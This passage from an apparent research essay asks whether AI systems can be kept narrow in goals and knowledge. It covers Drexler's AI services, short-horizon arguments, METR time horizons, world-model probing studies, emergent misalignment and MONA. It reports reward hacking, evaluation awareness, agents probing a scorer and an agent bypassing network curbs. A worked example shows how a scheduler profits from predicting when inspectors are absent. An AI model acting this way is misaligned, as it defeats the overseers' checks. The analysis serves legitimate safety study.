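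An agent need not be general. A trading program acts on its own and has one goal, so the argument about the slow clerk supports letting a narrow system act without widening its job. Gwern's argument about learning is a stronger objection to limiting what a system knows. A system can do better if it can model and control more of the layers between its calculations and the outside world. In the warehouse, the clerk who approves the moves is one of those layers. Gwern notes that drivers who follow a route-finding service change the traffic it predicts, so a better service would also have to predict the drivers.

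The web page *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a book about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that laboratories are making their systems more agentic because users want that. It adds that wanting a system to stay docile isn't enough to keep it that way, since training for effectiveness itself tends to produce agent-like behaviour.

### Many services in place of one agent

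Drexler's report is the fullest reply. He claims that his alternative, comprehensive AI services, could do everything people expect of a general agent, at superhuman levels, without any single system that pursues its own goals across the whole world. He starts from the premise that customers pay for services, such as a translated document or a proved theorem, and that no one service needs every ability. To meet every demand, an economy must be able to produce new services on request, and AI systems can do that work too.

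He pictures all possible tasks as a space, with similar tasks close together and each service covering a small area. When a request arrives, a matching system turns it into a list of numbers that marks its position, then finds the service whose position is nearest. Online shops already match customers to products this way on a scale of billions. If a request falls in a gap between these areas, it goes to a service that adapts an existing system or trains a new one. This costs more and takes longer the first time, but it fills the gap for later requests. From outside, the collection looks like one system that can do anything.

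Drexler's worked example is engineering design. One component talks with the client and turns sketches and remarks into a rough description. Another turns the description into technical specifications. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications, and successful designs go into a shared library for later use. Drexler expects strong optimisation to make these components safer, because a component that spends computation on anything other than its task scores worse for efficiency. He also says the scheme is no more complicated than a general agent that designs bridges, since the agent would have to carry out the same steps internally.

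He has two answers to the problem that human involvement slows AI systems down. In developing basic AI technology, he argues, only people who take part in every cycle of the work delay it, so developers can remove them and keep the people who set objectives or monitor progress. For decisions in the outside world, he accepts that speed will favour automatic control in missile defence or trading. But in high-level strategy, he thinks quality matters more than speed, and a system that could make an excellent decision could instead suggest a few excellent options and let a person choose. A strategy can also authorise fast responses in advance.

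Drexler concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He expects someone to build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to and the services he proposes would make it easier. He also warns that when developers compete for users, the most successful advice may be the most appealing rather than the most accurate.

Drexler argues for narrow tasks but does not argue for limiting what systems know. Translating well takes knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, and he expects strong incentives to give systems that knowledge. He also wants models that predict what people approve of, learned from news, fiction, law and film, to guide the other services. His architecture could therefore win in the market while containing detailed human models of the kind that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to avoid. Foundation models make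 this more likely, since one broadly trained model can run many separate services. Drexler later extended the services idea to large language models in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, and still treated general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

### Short horizons and long aims

Barak and Edelman (2022) accept that AI will surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, but doubt that it will need long-term goals to do so. They call a goal short-term if it yields a product that others can judge on its own merits, such as a program that meets its specification or a bridge design that carries a given load at the lowest cost. A long-term goal might be raising a company's value over a decade, where nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until its results are known. Their short-term systems go well beyond Karnofsky's tools, since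 they include ones that drive cars and trade shares.

They argue that people would lose control to AI only if systems with long-term goals dominated all others in several key areas, leaving anyone who used only short-term systems at a severe disadvantage. The relevant contest is then between a long-term AI and people helped by short-term AI. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other run entirely by AI, and expect the second to have little or no advantage.

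Barak and Edelman's main argument is that extra intelligence helps less as the time horizon grows. Good weather models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but their advantage shrinks over longer periods because the atmosphere becomes unpredictable. Barak and Edelman expect the same of company strategy. They cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests, in which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they reason, firms would pick their leaders from the top tenth of a per cent.

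The Swedish figures are weak evidence for a claim about machines. They compare people who differ modestly from one another, and boards also choose leaders for their contacts, confidence and experience, so the figures can't show what a system far outside the human range would achieve. A commenter on the essay also points out a gap in the logic, because Barak and Edelman have to rule out every kind of long-term strategy that works much better than human ones, while an AI needs only one.

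Barak and Edelman also argue that systems are hard to train on long-term objectives. If a system gets its reward only at the end of a long series of steps, and any step can lead to a dead end, the chance of a useful signal falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5 per cent chance of a dead end at each step, only 0.6 per cent of attempts get through 100 steps. They conclude that developers will train powerful systems on short objectives, and they see no reason why such training should reliably produce long-term goals. In principle, a language model could raise its score over a long text by repeating the word "blah", which lowers its score at first but makes every later word easy to predict. GPT-3, an early large language model, doesn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

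### Who keeps track of the whole job

Drexler's argument and Barak and Edelman's both depend on long work being divisible into short pieces. The pieces are easy to identify once a project is finished, but it is hard to choose them beforehand so that they fit together, without giving some component a picture of the whole.

The Bellman update shows that a system looking only one step ahead can serve a long-term aim if a planner supplies the foresight. Suppose a scheduler decides each evening where to put new stock. Putting it beside the bay saves the night shift 20 minutes. Putting it at the back keeps the bay clear for a large delivery in three weeks, which will save 90 minutes. A scheduler that counts only tonight's result chooses the bay. But if a planner adds a credit of 90 points for leaving the bay clear, against 20 for tonight's saving, the same scheduler chooses the back without any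 information about the delivery. With an accurate credit for every state, a system that looks one step ahead can do as well as one that looks to the end. In this example, the planner must know about the delivery to set the credit. MONA, a training method in which overseers score each step by where they expect it to lead, relies on the same division of labour.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues links the depth of a system's goals to the accuracy of the model it encodes. It applies to a group of components if together they act as one competent policy, but it doesn't determine which component holds the model. One component might store only the delivery dates and another only the state of the racks. When the two interact, however, a person, a third component or a rule that someone wrote in advance has to bring them together.

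Some fields already have tests that let a designer with a short horizon do work that must last. Barak and Edelman note that a bridge must stand for decades, yet engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. The test works because earlier engineers learned, over a long time, which measurements predict a collapse. Work divides well where such tests exist, but a commenter on their essay gives cases where they don't. Richard Hamilton had outlined a possible proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it was not at all obvious that his approach would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. In software, the commenter adds, an early long-term plan helps an engineer choose the right structure and can distinguish a great engineer from a good one.

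Both replies still need a part that models the whole. In Drexler's scheme, coordination and long-term planning are also services. Barak and Edelman give this role to people, with AI advisers that explain how each decision would improve some measure people understand, such as market share. That arrangement suits the proposal to keep systems ignorant, since the people can know about deliveries and inspections while the systems know only about carts. But it makes people responsible for dividing up and checking the work, and Gwern expects them to become the bottleneck there.

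Giving an AI longer tasks could save managers a lot of time. As a rough example, suppose a project would take a skilled person 2,000 hours, and a manager spends six minutes specifying and checking each piece that an AI does. The manager would spend 200 hours if each piece is an hour of the skilled person's work, but only 12.5 hours if each piece is 16 hours of it. Longer pieces take longer to check, so the real saving would be smaller, but there would still be a clear incentive to lengthen them.

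### Long tasks in 2026

The tasks that AI models can complete have been getting longer quickly. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

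In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks of that length, so they can't measure how far past that the newest models have gone. Most of the tasks involve software, where a computer can often check the result. The time a person would need also isn't the same as horizon or goal depth as defined earlier, because a 16-hour task may consist of many short steps, each easy to check.

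The figures also don't refute Barak and Edelman, because writing a program to a specification is a short-term goal by their definition, whether it takes an hour or a month. The figures do count against the stricter restriction, in which a system considers only its next action and a person combines the actions. Customers can now hand over a day's work at once and usually have little reason to divide it further.

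The laboratories want AI to do work that takes longer than a day. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It claims to have already built an automated research intern, which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit Barak and Edelman's prediction that AI would be better at the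 engineering than at judging what the project needs.

### When one developer holds back

If one developer builds only narrow systems while others sell general ones, the danger remains. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe with a general system. The overall risk is about 18 per cent. If one of them gives up general systems, the risk falls to about 17 per cent, and it may not fall at all if its customers move to the other nine, who use the money to build faster. Cotra expects that if enormously powerful systems are possible, someone will try to build them, perhaps an authoritarian government, and that everyone else will feel some pressure to get there first. She thinks coordination is possible, but only with a lot of preparation and agreement about the risks.

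The strength of this objection depends on how large an advantage general systems have. If Drexler is right that a collection of services gives customers everything a general agent would, a developer loses little by not building such an agent, and the services can help defend against anyone who does. If Barak and Edelman are right, a hostile long-term AI would face people with short-term systems of comparable power. Neither argument is very reassuring for a developer that also wants its systems to know little about people, because competing services need not have that limit.

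Developers' behaviour in 2026 gives evidence on both sides. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, which is the reasoning behind the coordination objection. But in September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the first of these alone, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

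After an agent got past network restrictions, OpenAI also paused other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. So companies do sometimes hold back without waiting for their rivals, at least for a time and after an accident. Broader commitments are weaker. Six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that month on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. These measures address the pace and supervision of development, and none commits a company to building systems with fewer goals or less knowledge, so a developer that adopted the proposal would still be alone.

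### What competition does to each restriction

Competition affects the four ways of demanding less differently. Training a model for fewer goals is expensive for a developer, because a broad model spreads its cost over many customers, but restricting the goals of the finished product is cheap. A warehouse that only needs its carts moved loses nothing if its scheduling system refuses unrelated requests. Competition therefore favours narrow products built on broad models, so the restriction survives mainly in the finished product, where it does least to limit what the system has learned.

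When an AI is limited to shorter tasks, the customer has to divide up the work. This takes little effort for translation, where each document stands alone, but a lot for a software project whose parts depend on one another. As models complete longer tasks reliably, it becomes harder to justify having managers divide them up. The limit should last longest in high-level decisions, where people have time to choose and, as Drexler observes, good reason to keep their authority.

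Restricting the range of conditions means either keeping the environment stable or accepting failure when it changes. A warehouse can fence off its carts and fix its layout, and many owners would pay for that if it made a cheaper system reliable. On public roads or in a hospital, the customer can't control the environment. A system that can handle unexpected events there will be worth far more than one that stops, and handling them requires causal knowledge.

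Customers accept a lower success rate when errors are easy to catch, as with code that can be tested, and METR's measure counts tasks that models complete only half the time. Where errors are harder to catch, a developer that deliberately makes its system fail more often loses sales. By the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the extra failures also do little to limit what the system knows about the world if it is deterministic and has many goals that each take a long series of steps.

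## Does training on narrow tasks produce narrow knowledge?

A developer who sells only narrow products still needs to know what the underlying system has learned, and the theorems about required knowledge can't be used to determine this. The theorem of Richens and colleagues establishes a minimum amount of knowledge that every system performing at a given level must encode. The proposal to keep systems ignorant depends on a maximum for what a particular trained system encodes, which doesn't follow from the minimum.

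Proofs that some tasks require little knowledge show that an ignorant system could do them. But a well-informed system could get the same score, so the proofs don't establish that training on these tasks produces an ignorant one.

A trained system can also know less than its performance suggests. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are so rarely full. Anyone who tests only whether its next move is legal will wrongly conclude that it keeps track of the game. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they assume success at longer goals, which the program would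 fail.

### A model of familiar play

MuZero learns a model of a game while it learns to play. The model turns the current position into a list of numbers, then predicts how the list will change after each move and what reward will follow. Training doesn't require it to predict the next screen, so there is little pressure for the list to include details that don't affect the score.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how much of a game MuZero's learned model captures. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted with the rewards the real game gave.

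When an agent played in its usual way, the predictions were almost exact for the next few moves but less accurate over five or ten. Errors were larger for sequences of moves the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft games, models saved early in training were also bad at evaluating the better strategies that the same agent found later.

MuZero normally chooses moves by searching through sequences of them, guided by a network that suggests the kinds of move it has favoured before. Jinke He and colleagues removed these suggestions, so that the search had to rely on MuZero's learned model. The search then did much worse in the pole game than one that used the game's true rules, and it failed completely in the other two games. The suggestions had kept the search to moves for which the model was accurate.

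MuZero's training objective is closely related to proper value equivalence, which requires a model to give every policy in a set its true value. But when He and colleagues tested trained models, they weren't fully accurate even for the policy that had produced their data. A scheduler trained in the same way would probably predict well for the routes it uses and badly for those it never tries. That is mildly encouraging for a designer who wants the scheduler to stay ignorant, but if it started to try other actions, further training would correct the model. The tests also measured only errors in predicted rewards, and a network can hold information that its reward predictions don't use.

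Narrow training can also produce a lot of knowledge within its subject. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, learned chess by playing against itself, with winning as its only goal. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) summarises research in which simple probes recovered a broad range of human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations, even though it had seen no human games. The concepts it formed were all about chess, because its training contained nothing else.

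### Good directions without a good map

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that gives good directions must have a map of the city. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, and wrote each taxi journey as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "south-west". They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after the length of each street was randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from journeys that took random turns.

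The networks produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new journeys, and the one trained on shortest routes usually found the shortest path. To test whether the networks had learned a map, the researchers compared pairs of journeys that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. Any continuation legal after one journey is legal after the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. On this test, where the true map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random journeys 0.50.

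The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 journeys from the network trained on random walks. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then took journeys from the true map and added errors at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors didn't explain the flaws in the network's map.

Detours caused much larger failures. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. For the network trained on shortest routes with simulated traffic, a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of valid journeys from 96 to 64 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance reduced it to 4 per cent. Journeys in its training data averaged about 50 turns, so at the 1 per cent rate roughly four journeys in ten would have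 included a detour, and most of these seem to have failed.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map inside the network trained on random walks. They compared its activations with the average pattern for each intersection, and for 99.6 per cent of intersections this identified the taxi's position at least nine times in ten. To test whether the network used this information, they took taxis one turn from their destination and replaced the pattern for the true position with the pattern for another intersection one turn from the same destination. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that would have been right from the false position.

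According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network had learned a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. At each step it has 1,600 numbers to represent more than 4,500 intersections, so the patterns for different intersections overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can dominate, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only there. This happened mostly late in long journeys that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in the training data. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every turn, the network's success with detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent, and its score for treating equivalent journeys alike rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The remaining shortfall suggests that losing track of position explains only part of the problem, or that the repair was incomplete.

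The researchers found no such map in the networks trained on efficient routes, and could recover few of the intersections or streets from them. These networks had instead learned a signal for the direction of the destination. When the researchers altered it, the taxi went roughly the new way.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with simulated traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position named correctly by the probe of Vafa and colleagues | 91% | 92% | 99% |
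| Intersections identified at least nine times in ten by Beckmann and colleagues | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Streets that a probe recovered | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Median error in following the altered compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Journeys completed when a detour was likely at each turn | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Of these networks, only those trained on efficient routes do a task that customers would pay for. They learned enough to give good directions but little that would help after an unexpected turn. This is the best evidence here that narrow training can produce narrow knowledge. The comparison isn't clean, because the network trained on random walks also had far more data, 4.7 billion items against 1.7 billion and 120 million for the others. A smaller network trained on random walks identified intersections just as well as the larger one, so network size doesn't explain the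 difference.

The top two rows of the table show conflicting results for the networks trained on efficient routes. The probe of Vafa and colleagues identified the taxi's position correctly more than 90% of the time, while the method of Beckmann and colleagues suggests that the networks hardly distinguish most intersections. The studies read the activations in different ways, and one method may miss information that is present. A designer who used only the stricter method could therefore conclude that a network lacks information that another probe can extract from it.

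Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. In a smaller network whose training they followed, information about legal turns emerged before the network could reliably tell individual intersections apart. The network began with a coarse model, which did not distinguish between intersections with the same legal turns, and refined it with more training. If other networks learn in this order, a system that has a coarse model today may develop a more detailed one simply because its developers train it for longer.

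### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data.

Someone who knows Newton's law can also calculate the force between a planet and its sun, which is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a small set of examples) to predict this force, using the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system's orbits. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

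Researchers took a network that had learned to predict orbits, fine-tuned it on forces from 10,000 simulated solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. A comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time. The network had learned to predict orbits without learning Newton's law.

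This isn't surprising. In these simulations a planet follows an ellipse, so a system can predict its path without knowing the force, by fitting an ellipse to its past positions and continuing the curve, as Kepler did before Newton. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that transformers can learn either this method or one that uses the force. When the network could use the last 100 positions, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it could use only the last two, the reverse was true. Two positions show where the planet is and how fast it is moving, and the force then determines where it goes next.

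Networks trained on the same task learned different things depending on how much of the past they received as input. Those with a long record predicted more accurately, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen one that had learned the ellipse. But the network limited to two positions learned the more general law. Liu and colleagues speculate that a system with this law would cope better with trajectories unlike any in its training data. Shortening a system's memory to limit its knowledge might therefore teach it less about the past but more about the underlying mechanism.

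Liu and colleagues also found a technical reason for some of the earlier failure. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started without knowing which bins were next to each other. Even after 20 billion items of training data, its representation of space was patchy. A transformer can learn a much better one if developers use fewer bins. Developers can also give it the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with a little noise added in training to stop small errors from building up. So a network's ignorance may come from how its developers encode the data, and they could remove it by accident in a later version.

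### Board positions from lists of moves

In 2023 Li and colleagues trained a transformer on random games of Othello, in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. The network saw only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, but it learned to make legal moves, and probes could recover the position of the discs from its activations. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, recounts that similar probes gave poor results for a network trained on a much smaller set of games between people. He suspected that the dataset was too small.

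Karvonen trained a network with 50 million parameters on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess. The network received each game as plain text and learned only to predict the next character. It made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. A probe identified what stood on each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent for an untrained network of the same design.

He then tested whether the network used this information. He chose a piece that the network was about to move and deleted it from the internal picture of the board, leaving the text of the game unchanged. After this edit, 92 per cent of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with about 41 per cent before. So this network's internal picture affects its choice of move.

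Later research supports parts of this account and disputes others. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. But when the taxi researchers tested two Othello networks in 2024, the one trained on artificial games of random moves did well, while the one trained on championship games did poorly and failed immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves. As with the taxis, skilled play gave the network less information about the structure of its world than random play did.

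In 2025 Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned Othello and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to have kept enough information about the board to work out the legal moves, and to have merged positions that allowed the same next moves. This is the kind of coarse model that narrow training is meant to produce, although the designers didn't plan it.

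Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 chess networks more severely, using an adversary that played white and chose legal moves likely to provoke an illegal reply. One network had learned from 10 million random games by ordinary prediction. It made an illegal move in 17 per cent of games when white played the legal move the network rated most likely, and in 97 per cent when white was the adversary.

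None of Balogh and Jelasity's 24 networks always followed the rules of chess, and in most of them the board position that a probe recovered did not affect the next move. This conflicts with Karvonen's result, perhaps partly because Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer of each network, while Karvonen's most accurate board probes used earlier layers. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark of 10 million games, includes random legal play to test whether networks track the board in games unlike those humans play.

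These networks need a picture of the whole board to predict the next character perfectly, even though the task sounds tiny. If two positions differ in a way that matters to the rules, some sequence of later moves is legal in one and illegal in the other, so a network that always predicts legal moves must tell the positions apart.

A system learns things its job doesn't require when its training objective differs from that job. A program that only has to play legal chess doesn't need to estimate how strong the players are, but Karvonen's network learned to do this because it helped predict people's moves. A system acquires whatever knowledge improves its score on its training data, and its later job may not require much of that knowledge.

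### Why narrow fine-tuning leaves knowledge in place

The training objective differs most from the job in products made from general language models. Developers pretrain such a model on a huge amount of human text before they fine-tune it for one job. A warehouse scheduler made this way might need only 10,000 cart orders for fine-tuning, because the pretrained model can already read the orders and follow instructions. This prior knowledge makes narrow products cheap to build, but a designer who wants an ignorant system would want to keep it out.

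Fine-tuning adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error on the new examples. If a parameter has no effect on the answers to those examples, the adjustment is zero. Suppose a very simple scheduler predicts the delay to a cart as

delay = a × load + b × inspector,

where "inspector" is 1 when an inspector is present and 0 otherwise. During pretraining the system learned that b is 5 minutes. The developers then fine-tune it on night shifts, when no inspector is ever present. The adjustment to b is proportional to the value of "inspector", which is 0 in every example, so b stays at exactly 5 however long the fine-tuning lasts. The first time an inspector arrives, the scheduler will add five minutes to its estimate.

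In a real network, the same parameters serve many purposes, so fine-tuning on one subject can accidentally disturb knowledge of another. Developers can also add a penalty that shrinks every parameter towards zero, which would slowly erase b. But reducing the error on cart orders does not by itself push the network to forget inspectors. A customer who tests the finished scheduler only on cart orders won't discover what else it can do.

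There is some direct evidence, though thin, that earlier structure survives fine-tuning. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, a language model with about 70 billion parameters, on risky financial data, which lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Adding a pattern of activations associated with honesty, extracted from the model before this fine-tuning, to the fine-tuned model's activations raised the score to 79.4 per cent with one method and 74.6 per cent with another, both above the original. Because the old pattern still worked, the fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour without reorganising the way it represented honesty. The experiment covers one model, one dataset and one trait, and honesty is not a body of facts like the habits of an inspector.

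### Narrow training with broad effects

The same experiment shows that narrow fine-tuning can have effects far beyond its subject. On a general test before the fine-tuning on financial data, the model gave no misaligned answers, meaning answers that conflict with what its developers intend. Afterwards, 40.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Adding the honesty pattern reduced the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method.

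Betley and colleagues had already reported this effect, called emergent misalignment. They found that fine-tuning a language model on narrow material, such as code with security flaws, could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Examples of risky investments contain little about how to behave badly in other conversations, so the model must have drawn on something it learned earlier, presumably a general idea of bad or careless conduct, which the examples made more influential.

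Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions producing much worse answers than others. The activations a question produced before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule, looking for a model that learned the narrow material equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Their results suggest that a fine-tuned model's behavior outside its narrow task depends partly on its state before fine-tuning.

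Emergent misalignment is mainly a finding about behaviour and doesn't measure what a model knows, but it is evidence against the idea that narrow examples make a narrow system. If fine-tuning had left the model able to handle only finance, its answers to other questions might have become useless, but they would not have become misaligned in ways that require understanding the question.

### Where the task is a fair guide

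A task's demands best predict what a system knows when its developers train it from scratch in a simulator that contains only what the job involves. The simulator limits what the system can learn in a way the theorems can't, because a system can't learn an inspector's habits from a world that has no inspectors. Within that limit, it is safer to assume that the system will learn nearly everything. MuZero's model was accurate only for familiar play, but the taxi network trained on random walks learned most of the street map. Developers who vary the training conditions to make a scheduler robust will tend to get a fuller model, like the taxi network's.

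Systems trained from scratch on records of skilled behaviour may learn less about their environment than their performance suggests. In the taxi experiments, however, the networks trained on efficient routes had this gap in their knowledge and completed almost no journeys with frequent detours. A warehouse owner whose aisles are sometimes blocked would reject a scheduler with this weakness or ask for more varied training, which would teach it more about the layout. Records produced by people may also contain information about them that is unrelated to the job.

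When developers start from a model pretrained on human text, the task is a poor guide to what the model knows. Harwood and colleagues calculate that the best routes through the larger warehouse amount to about 46 bits of information. A scheduler built from a 70-billion-parameter language model would have to encode those 46 bits to choose the best routes, but it would also start with much of what its training text contained about supervisors, inspections and the ways people get around them.

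## Are the overseers part of the task?

A scheduler built from a language model starts with a lot of information about supervisors, and one trained from scratch may learn some. Whether that information helps the scheduler depends on how trainers score its work.

### What it costs not to know the inspector

Suppose the scheduler chooses each morning between careful work and quick work. Careful work earns 0.8 points whether or not an inspector comes. Quick work earns 1 point if no inspector comes and loses 1 point if one does. An inspector comes on 20 per cent of days.

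Suppose a scheduler earns 0.8 points a day for careful work. Quick work earns 1 point on most days but loses 1 point on the 20 per cent of days when there is an inspection. If the scheduler can't predict inspections, quick work earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.6 points a day on average, so it does best to work carefully every day and earn 0.8. If it can predict every inspection, it works carefully on those days and quickly on the others, earning 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.96. The best it can do without predicting inspections is therefore 0.16 points below the possible 0.96, a regret of 16.7 per cent. Any system with lower regret must have some model of the inspector, even though the job is about as narrow as a job can be, with a single goal, two actions and a horizon of one day.

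If the scheduler is allowed more regret, it needs only a rough model of the inspector. Quick work is the better choice on any day when the chance of an inspection is below 10 per cent. If the scheduler knows only that the inspector never comes on two particular days out of every five, it can hurry on those days, earn 0.88 on average and halve its regret to 8.3 per cent. To reduce its regret to 5 per cent, it must identify at least 56 of the 80 uninspected days in every 100. To eliminate regret it must identify all 80, and anyone who recorded which days it hurried could then reconstruct the inspector's calendar.

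The cost of ignorance also depends on how often the inspector comes.

| Share of days with an inspection | Best average without predictions | Best average with perfect predictions | Regret without predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.998 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 9.1% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 18.4% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.96 | 16.7% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 11.1% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 2.4% |
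| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% |

When inspections are very rare, a scheduler that can't predict them can hurry every day and accept the occasional loss. When inspections happen every day, there is nothing to predict. With these scores, predicting inspections helps most when they fall on about one day in ten. A heavier penalty doesn't remove the gain from prediction. If the scheduler lost 10 points instead of 1, hurrying would be worthwhile only when the chance of no inspection was above 98 per cent. But with inspections on 20 per cent of days, perfect predictions would still raise its average score from 0.8 to 0.96.

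If the inspector draws lots each morning after the scheduler has made its choice, the best possible average is 0.8, not 0.96, and a scheduler that always works carefully has no regret. It still needs to know that inspections happen on more than one day in ten, but it doesn't need a calendar.

The scheduler also gains nothing from predicting inspections if its reward depends on the true result. Suppose quick work is really worth only 0.5 points because it damages some of the stock, and the scheduler gets 0.5 whether or not anyone sees the damage. Careful work then scores higher every day, and a scheduler that knows the inspector's calendar scores no higher than one that doesn't.

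In general, a system must model its overseers to the extent that its reward depends on their judgement, however narrow the task. Nayebi observes that no theorem can force a system to draw distinctions its goals never test, but a reward based on an overseer's judgement does test distinctions about the overseer. If that judgement always agrees with the truth, the system can do well by knowing the truth alone. It gains from knowing more about its overseers only where they go wrong, so it benefits from learning the facts designers would least like it to know, such as which days the overseers are absent or which rows of pallets they skip.

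Some jobs avoid the problem because no one has to judge them. The rules of chess settle who has won, and a computer can check a formal proof. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that some safety techniques based on human feedback might still work if an independent algorithm supplied the feedback. In a warehouse, scales at the bay could record what arrives. The scheduler would then have a reason to learn about faults in the scales, but much less reason to learn about the staff.

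Trained systems do seem to pick up information about how people test them. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models' awareness of being under evaluation rose during training. In August 2026 METR found that agents in a cyber evaluation had tried to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Approval at every step

A scheduler with a short horizon seems to have no reason to consider the inspector, since a system that counts only its next move gains nothing at nine o'clock from knowing about an inspection at noon. But someone then has to plan ahead for long jobs. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes a way for overseers to do this.

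The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from a whole sequence of steps, so a system can learn to use one step to prepare a trick that pays off several steps later. Overseers may not recognise the preparation when they see it. Under MONA, the system instead picks the action a in state s that maximises

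r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

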